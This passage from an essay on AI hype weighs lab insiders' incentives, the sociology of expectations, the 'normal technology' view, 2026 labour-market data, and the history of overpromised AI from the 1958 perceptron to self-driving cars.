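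The believers' better argument about dates is that AI research is largely mathematics and programming, so systems good at both could help build their successors faster. *Beyond the AI hype*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, gives this as one reason not to compare AI with the metaverse and other fads, which could not improve themselves. Christiano thinks this feedback might be strong enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of improvements that ends in superintelligence, but he calls the existing evidence "very uncertain". The feedback could also fade as good ideas become harder to find or as labs run short of computing power.

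### Selection, salaries and deadlines

Labs attract people who already believe in what they are building. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 qualified researchers expect AI to transform the world within ten years, and that 30% of these believers join a lab but only 3% of the others do. The labs end up with 300 believers and 270 doubters. A view that one in ten researchers holds is now the majority view inside the labs, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. If the labs then promote the most enthusiastic people, their leaders will be even more convinced.

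The early believers also knew one another. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave money to OpenAI, disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* quotes the disclosure as a reason for outsiders to re-examine these people's decisions. The relationships do not make any of them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

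Believers can answer that selection affects both sides, since academics who think AI has little substance rarely apply to the labs and so seldom see new systems early. They can also point to people who started out doubtful, such as François Chollet, who designed a test called ARC-AGI to expose what AI could not do. CFG reports that when OpenAI's models did well on it in late 2024, he said he needed to "switch my worldview". Conversions like his are stronger evidence than another statement from someone who has believed since 2008, but they need to be weighed against the sceptics who saw the same results and did not change their minds.

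Money can also shape belief after a person is hired. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly all AI company staff, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. That gives them a reason to think AI will soon be hugely valuable and its risks are manageable, and no reason to call for a halt. So pay might explain much of the optimism inside the labs, but it is a poor explanation for Christiano's warning or for Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in protest that September.

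The deadline is the weakest part of the case. A well-supported claim about what AI can do now may come with a date that is little more than a guess. Christiano says his percentages express "subjective beliefs" and do not come from a precise model. OpenAI has predicted that AI may be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

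People who accept the same results still disagree about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Their finances do not explain the gap. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares to stay free to criticise it. Erdil, who gave the later date, has more to gain from excitement about AI because he co-founded a start-up that sells training material to AI labs.

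Both men still think the world urgently needs a plan, and the believers' main reply about deadlines is that even a 20% chance of something so drastic is reason enough to act. This is a good argument for precautions, but it makes the warnings hard to test. Suppose one person gives a takeover a 10% chance in a given year and another gives it 4%. They put the chance of no takeover at 90% and 96%. If the year passes without one, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is about 0.94, which is only weak evidence against the more alarming forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is easier to check because he expects superintelligence to arrive that year.

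## Two middle views: hype without a planner, and real progress with slow effects

Sociologists who study technology argue that hype about AI can arise without anybody setting out to deceive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can improve quickly and still take a long time to change how most people live and work. Someone who accepts both arguments can think that lab leaders are honest and their machines impressive, and still doubt the leaders' claims about how AI will affect society.

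### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente studied promises about new technologies in the early 1990s. In 2006 he, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad set out a field they called the sociology of expectations. Its main idea is that a statement about the future has effects in the present, whether or not it turns out to be right. A promise attracts money and staff. Investors, customers and officials then turn it into specific demands that engineers have to meet. Van Lente called this the promise-requirement cycle.

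The belief that bigger language models would be better ones went through the whole cycle in about five years:

1. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improved in a regular way as engineers made them larger and gave them more data and computing power. This was a research result, but it also implied that more money would buy better AI.
2. ChatGPT's success made the promise more believable. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI.
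3. Rival labs now needed huge amounts of computing power just to be taken seriously. In 2025 OpenAI set out to raise up to $40 billion in one round, and the backers of the Stargate project justified a plan to spend $500 billion by the need to stay competitive, as Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) recounts in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.
4. Users compared the results with the promise. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many of them.
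5. The company adjusted the promise. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that OpenAI was putting more effort into usable products and sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. It also kept building bigger models, and a new cycle began.

Nobody had to lie at any of these steps. The researchers reported what they had measured, the investors backed a method that seemed to work, and rivals copied them to avoid falling behind. But the cycle changed what got built, because money that went into giant language models and data centres could not go into other approaches.

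It also means that hype can partly fulfil itself. Törnberg (2025) argues that stories about online platforms' future profits bring in investment, which gives the companies real power. An exaggerated claim that attracts $40 billion is a little more likely to come true than the same claim without the money. This effect is limited, because money can pay for a larger model but cannot make it better if the method has stopped working.

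*Modeling Hype* makes a similar argument with a simulation in which expectations follow performance, the media amplify those expectations, and adoption funds further research. A simulation can show that feedback alone could produce booms and busts, but not that feedback alone produced the AI boom.

### People who dislike hype and use it anyway

Interviews with founders give more direct evidence of the pressure. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), founders of AI start-ups complained about competitors who "got to use the hype term" without doing serious technical work. But most of their investors and clients could not judge an AI system, and one founder found some of them "totally disinterested in the technical details". When founders explained the science behind their products, listeners sometimes found the explanation confusing or unconvincing. So founders with quite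 different methods described them in the same inflated language. One thought investors' fear of missing a deal drove the hype.

Other people in the industry see hype as something that happens elsewhere. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) reports on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who worked with AI in New York. Interviewees contrasted themselves with the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, although they drew on the same visions of AI transforming the world and profited from them. The contrast helped make the New York companies look legitimate and worth investing in. Thirty-seven interviews in one city cannot show how common this attitude is, and they give only the New Yorkers' side of the comparison. Still, they are a reason not to give a founder much credit for disowning hype.

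### Analysts who grade promises

Industry analysts are now paid to sort some of these promises. In *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of their book *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) distinguish between "wild" and "tamed" hype. Wild hype consists of bold claims that nobody checks, typically from a charismatic founder who escapes blame because the evidence arrives after public attention has moved on. Analysts at firms such as Gartner tame hype by questioning a company about its claims and grading them.

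A start-up that sells software to businesses begins by briefing an analyst on its plans. Analysts expect exaggeration, and one told Pollock and Williams that some companies' claims were "lies". Analysts ask whether the start-up has paying customers and whether those customers have benefited. Over several meetings, they watch whether the evidence gets stronger or the founder just repeats the story. They may then include the company in a ranking or name it a "Cool Vendor", a label for promising newcomers. Analyst firms sell these judgments, along with products such as Gartner's hype cycle, to organisations deciding what to buy.

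Grading can make claims more accurate, because companies that expect questions have a reason to bring evidence. But companies can also learn how to pass, and many hire "analyst relations" specialists who coach them to present their promises in the form analysts prefer. Pollock and Williams concede that analysts cannot verify claims about the future and that grading can create new hype. They have only anecdotal evidence that it restrains wild hype. The heads of AI labs can predict the arrival of superintelligence on a podcast without an analyst's approval, so the most urgent claims about AI mostly escape this system.

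### Promises too large to check

Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which concerns a particular product or breakthrough and usually fades quickly, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. An analyst can ask a software company for satisfied customers, but nobody can yet test promises about what AGI will do for humanity, so investors can stay excited about them for much longer.

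Belsunces Gonçalves identified nine kinds of uncertainty in statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI. Four concern what AGI is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness about any of these lets different investors imagine different benefits and lets promoters revise a promise without admitting that it failed.

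The dates in the paper fit this account less well. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate was 2028, Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that changes in such dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. But these are three people's opinions about systems they may define differently, which is too little evidence to tell whether dates move when a company needs money. Legg's date was seventeen years away when he gave it, but anyone will be able to check it in 2028. The idea of deep hype fits OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit "all of humanity" much better than it fits Musk's claim that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2027.

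Belsunces Gonçalves also sees some intent in the process. The paper says of AGI's uncertain economic value that "this ambiguity is no accident", and that venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* goes further and blames "hype puppeteers" who use the myth of innovation to satisfy shareholders. A collective process can include some people who push it along on purpose. Public statements are poor evidence of how many do, because an honest enthusiast and a calculating one would say much the same things.

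### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important and compare it to electricity. They call it "normal" because they expect its effects to depend, as electricity's did, on how people put it to use, which takes time even when the technology improves fast.

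Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find out what they can do with the product, for instance by making simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own causes of delay. A model's test score does not show whether a product built on it will be useful, so developers have to build the product and try it. Users then need time to learn how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Organisations are slower still, because many people have to agree to change at once. Air traffic control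 still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems caused by the failure to modernise.

In law, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the technology spreads only when many law firms adopt the tool. Even then, the time saved may be modest. If research and drafting take up 30% of the time needed to finish a case, and AI makes them ten times as fast, the case still takes 73% as long as before, because clients, opponents and courts work at their old pace. Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the case would take 70% as long.

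Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who think AI is spreading at record speed confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a capability in a day by making it available. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, how much and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. In one survey, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. About 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These numbers predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about how adoption begins than about how fast it is going now.

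On this view, a lab can be right about what its model can do and wrong about how soon everyone will feel the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because they had never predicted that progress would stop. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore do not refute them. This also makes the view hard to test, since it fits both fast and slow progress. They did make some testable predictions. They expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

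### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might spread faster than past technologies, which could not help people adopt them. A dynamo could not redesign the factory around it, but a capable AI agent might learn a firm's procedures, connect its old software and train its staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this case for rapid change alongside the case for slow change, which rests on regulation, legal liability and the difficulty of reorganising a company. It finds the evidence mixed. AI's small effect on the economy so far could mean that adoption is slow, or it could be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which output per worker stagnates or dips while firms reorganise, then rises steeply.

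The blogger oliviahelens makes a related objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that although AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, that does not make it continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically right, because a slow start is expected under either view and so is weak evidence for choosing between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model does not change a licensing law or shorten a clinical trial. Their reply works best for regulated fields such as medicine, and less well for software companies, where a manager can hand a task to an AI agent without asking a regulator. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close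 to that. A year later OpenAI was predicting that AI might fully automate AI research within 18 months. OpenAI has an interest in that forecast, but it concerns the condition that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

### What the 2026 labour data measure

To study AI's effect on jobs, researchers usually estimate how exposed each occupation is, meaning how many of its tasks AI could help with or do, and then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several studies of this kind. The method shows whether exposed jobs are doing worse but not whether AI is the reason.

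Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP to follow one set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Their employment grew by about 6% from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The overall figures therefore don't support Blix and Glimmer's claim that an AI jobs crisis is already under way.

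The figures for young workers are worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 workers, they would now have 89 and 110, which is the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. In July 2025 it was 15%. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

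Several details point towards AI. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes borrowing costs a less convincing explanation.

Other details count against AI as the cause. Employment in the two sets of occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, rejected AI as the explanation.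 SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of AI, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

Canadian figures give less reason to blame AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed occupations were to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* adds that growth was weaker among people aged 15 to 29 and among those without a bachelor's degree. Weaker growth among people without a degree is surprising if AI is mainly replacing graduates in office jobs.

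MoneySense summarized the main result of a later Statistics Canada study of hiring in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work, relative to those in less exposed ones. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Total employment can grow while people who lose an exposed job take longer to find another.

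France's central bank surveyed some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees about their use of AI from late February to early April (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of these firms, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using AI more, for 38% of firms, was a lack of things to use it for. This is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since most firms have the technology but few have worked out how to benefit from it. The same firms expected larger gains, and a moderately negative effect on employment, within three years.

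The French Treasury (DG Trésor) judges that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. AI can replace some workers but raise demand for others by making them more productive, and researchers have not had enough time to measure the net effect. The first redundancies the Treasury attributes to AI are mainly in finance and IT, which are among the industries most exposed to it.

These data count against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but they are compatible with harm to young people starting office careers. They also don't show whether the effects will keep growing slowly or soon speed up. The American data end in June 2026, before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and before that autumn's mathematical results, and the French firms answered even earlier. Payroll data also don't bear on Christiano's warning about a takeover, which could happen while employment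 was still growing.

Later figures could be more decisive. In the American data, the gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in eleven months. If the gap keeps growing at that pace and stays confined to the young, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look better. If employment of experienced workers suddenly fell in many industries at once, within a year or two of the 2026 models, that would be strong evidence that organisations no longer need decades to adapt.

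## How earlier promises about AI turned out, from 1958 to self-driving cars

Scientists, governments and companies have been predicting when AI will change people's lives since the 1950s, and most of the dates they gave have passed. Many of the early promises came from academics with nothing to sell, so their record helps to show how much of today's exaggeration can be attributed to commercial incentives.

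### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy's research office showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was designing at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with Navy funding. In the demonstration, a computer learned after about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

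In an article that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) explained how the perceptron would work. Light-sensitive points sent signals through random connections to "association units", some of which pushed the machine towards one answer, such as "square", and some towards another, such as "circle". When an experimenter showed it a square and forced the right answer, the active units on the "square" side grew stronger. A new square would tend to activate many of the same units, so the machine would usually answer "square". Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly name an unfamiliar one 85% of the time.

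He thought such a machine could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and that a later one might translate speech. But he warned readers not to expect practical uses soon, and said the next stage might take two years or ten.

The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) left out that warning. It announced that the idea of a machine that recognises its surroundings without any human training had been "successfully demonstrated and proven". According to Rosenblatt, the completed simulations used a version that needed a person to guide it. Without guidance, that version ended up giving the same answer to everything. He had a mathematical proof that a modified version would sort images unaided, but he was still testing that version. Rosenblatt made bold claims himself, and his article opened by announcing the birth of a machine with human qualities, but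 his sponsor made stronger claims than he did, and the newspaper's were stronger still.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain patterns. Funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) Open Philanthropy study of old AI forecasts. But Rosenblatt was right about what this kind of machine could do, and the people who gave up on it in 1969 were wrong. Neural networks descended from the perceptron were reading cheques for banks in the 1990s and translating speech in the 2010s.

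### Simon and Newell's forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous forecasts of the period, which Simon read out at a dinner for operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. It also predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

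Neither man had a product. Newell worked for the Carnegie Institute of Technology and for RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force supported. Their main evidence was a program they wrote with a colleague, which could prove theorems in logic. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), from the blog Conversable Economist, reprints long passages of the talk, including Simon's warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

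The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon was pleased, but disappointed by how it had won. Early AI researchers had believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human thought. Deep Blue won mainly by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess.

When the forecast about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s but was little known outside the field. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, 59 years after the deadline, clearly qualifies. The forecast about psychology failed, and the one about music is harder to score because critics still disagree about what computers compose.

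Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a colleague who knew chess well and laughed at Simon's prediction. The colleague also remembered Simon saying that such predictions galvanise a field. If so, Simon cared about the effect of his forecasts as well as their accuracy, like a founder who sets an impossible launch date to make engineers hurry.

Simon's boldest forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, though people usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate the forecast, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

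That caveat limits Simon's prediction about employment, but not his prediction about what machines would be able to do. Comparative advantage concerns how to divide jobs efficiently between people and machines. Even if a machine were better than people at everything, it could still leave them the jobs in which its lead was smallest. By 1980 machines could do only a small part of human work, and in December 2026 they still cannot do all of it.

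### Machine translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years" (Hutchins, 2004).

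The US government paid for a decade of research into machine translation because it wanted to read Soviet science. The National Science Foundation spent about $6.6 million and the CIA gave Georgetown a further $1.3 million, according to grant records published by the National Academies. In 1964 the sponsors asked a committee for an independent opinion. Its report, ALPAC (1966), found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive.

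John Pierce of Bell Labs, the committee's chairman, had heard such promises before. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer would one day read handwriting faster than a person. Muehlhauser quotes Pierce's reply: "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. That view was too pessimistic, because the US Air Force and American and European atomic energy agencies were already using rough machine translations, which satisfied many readers who needed information quickly. Free machine translation arrived on the web in 1997, and Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016. Dostert's prediction was off by about five years if rough translation in a few fields was enough, and by about forty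 if he meant something the public would use.

### Whether there was a first AI winter

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill assessed the whole field of AI for the Science Research Council. His report supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious work meant to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities. Popular histories often blame Lighthill and funding cuts in the United States for a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980.

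The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this story in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He points out that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The report is therefore poor evidence that a neutral judge had lost faith in AI.

Haigh also looked for signs that the field shrank. The AI special interest group of the ACM, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books also rose steadily through the 1970s.

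Joining a society costs little, so these figures measure interest better than they measure funding. Haigh accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered. Much of the money for AI at MIT and Stanford had come from the Pentagon's research agency, which Congress barred in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. People from those places later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. Nils Nilsson, who was working in AI at the time, remembered 1975 as the start of a boom.

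There were funding cuts in Britain, at a few American laboratories, and in research on translation and neural networks, but no general collapse. There was probably only one AI winter, rather than the two usually counted. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) objects to the winter metaphor itself, because AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which keep improving when funds are short, and because the word "winter" suggests that another slump is bound to follow.

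Most researchers had stopped believing in Simon's timetable before Lighthill reported. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty years.

### Expert systems and the bust of the late 1980s

The AI winter that nobody disputes followed the field's first commercial boom, when companies were buying expert systems. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this infection". *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how people built them. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules and tried them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that had led to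 it and asked the specialist what to change. Separate software applied the rules, so a company could reuse that software for another subject by loading different rules.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with the method, said that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgment of a good professional. He co-founded three companies, so he had a financial as well as a scientific interest in the claim.

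XCON, the best-known expert system, did work. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed assembly plans, starting with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By one textbook's estimate, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

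Governments made promises about AI too. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington paid for "a kind of space shuttle program" for expert systems. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Its managers promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. They assumed that existing methods would work on a large scale once computers were faster.

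Customers soon found that the rules were expensive to maintain. Every new DEC product needed new rules, and changing one rule could upset the results of others. In 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies had bought the software so that they would need fewer experts, but they then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it. A shortage of these specialists was pushing up wages, and most of the companies could not afford them.

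The makers of Lisp machines began losing their market around 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp nearly as well for much less money. The larger of the two MIT companies, Symbolics, went bankrupt in 1993. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, though its speech recognition research went well. Japan closed the Fifth Generation project in 1992 after spending about $400 million without commercial success. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

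In 1984, when AI's annual conference was starting to feel like a trade show, Drew McDermott of Yale asked his fellow researchers to imagine that within five years the Pentagon's vehicles would not move, the Japanese project would fail, the start-ups would collapse and researchers would rename their work to get grants. He called this a worst case and did not expect it, but most of it happened within about eight years. His warning deserved more attention than the sales figures did, because he was speaking against his own field's interests at the height of its popularity.

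Muehlhauser notes that excitement in the 1980s was mainly about useful, specialised products, not machines with human intelligence. This was ordinary hype in Belsunces Gonçalves's sense, and it ended as such hype usually does, because buyers could see whether the products saved them money.

Like expert systems, relational databases (which store information in linked tables) began as a bold academic idea, won their inventors major prizes, and were sold by start-ups with university connections. Companies could run the databases without an unusual team of specialists, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. In 1982 an investor would have struggled to tell the two technologies apart by their promoters' enthusiasm.

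### Watson and the radiologists

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the company set out to use it in medicine. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that Watson would support its mission to end cancer. Neither organisation gave a date for ending cancer. The centre spent $62 million on a system to advise doctors before shelving the project, according to a University of Texas audit, and doctors never used the system to treat patients.

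Watson answered quiz questions by searching a large body of text for possible answers and scoring them. This suited a quiz because the answers were already written down. A cancer patient's history is scattered through doctors' notes full of abbreviations, and the best treatment for that patient is often not written down anywhere. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM's own documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from a related product, which specialists had trained partly on invented cases. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022. Haigh puts the company's losses on the venture in the billions.

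In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who was working part-time for Google, told a Toronto audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he conceded it might take ten. Google was developing medical AI, but Hinton was not selling a radiology product.

Hinton's longer deadline has also passed. AI now does several parts of the job well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support for breast screening found more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with unusual cases, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image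 analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His defence is fair as far as the technology goes, but he gave career advice as well as predicting that software would read images well. A medical student who followed that advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that was short of staff ten years later.

### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk has given new deadlines for self-driving cars almost every year. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla's cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In January 2022 he said he would be shocked if Tesla's software did not become safer than a human driver that year. In July 2025 he said Tesla's taxis could probably serve half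 the American population by December.

None of this happened on time. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides there without one. Before then, the company had been selling an option called Full Self-Driving, at one point for $15,000. Buyers were paying for a feature that did not yet exist, and the deadlines gave them a reason to buy early.

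Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has done much better. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In February 2026 it announced that it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

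Waymo has also missed targets. In 2018 it announced a plan for Jaguar to build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2026 it reported about 57,000 trips a day, or 6% of that. It did reach a narrower goal by running cars with costly sensors in cities it had mapped in detail, whereas Musk was promising cars that could drive almost anywhere using cameras.

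Musk's dates for driverless taxis were all wrong, although the taxis themselves were not a fantasy. False deadlines can waste other people's effort. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *AI Perception vs. Reality* that social scientists were already working out new occupations for displaced truck drivers because of predictions about self-driving trucks that proved wildly optimistic.

### Why the promises failed

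Most of these people had solved a small version of a problem and assumed that more of the same work would solve the full version. In 1982 Fortune called this the "first-step fallacy". The clearest example is SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It could hold an impressive conversation about a table of toy blocks, and many researchers expected its methods to lead to a general understanding of language. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous conversation and that the program was unreliable even when it talked about blocks.

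The hard parts were usually the ones a demonstration left out, such as ambiguous sentences, new products, untidy medical notes and strange events on the road. Each such case was rare, but handling them all took most of the work. People outside a project could seldom see how many were still unsolved.

Even without customers, the academics who overpromised had a financial interest in their forecasts because they needed sponsors. In its first decades AI produced little that anyone could sell, and Haigh argues that the field's health depended on convincing rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when money was scarce, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

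Money does not explain every overly optimistic prediction about AI. I. J. Good had no AI laboratory to finance, yet in 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate back, expecting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Some people overestimate AI simply because they find it exciting and can imagine the finished machine more easily than the obstacles.

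Commerce may have had more effect on the length of the deadlines. Simon and Good, who were not selling anything, predicted ten or twenty years, while Musk, who had a product to sell, predicted one or two and gave a new date when the old one passed. These are too few cases to prove the point, and Hinton and Dostert fall in between. But sellers have a reason that professors don't to keep the date close, since a customer who can wait twenty years will not pay today.

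### Which forecasts people remember

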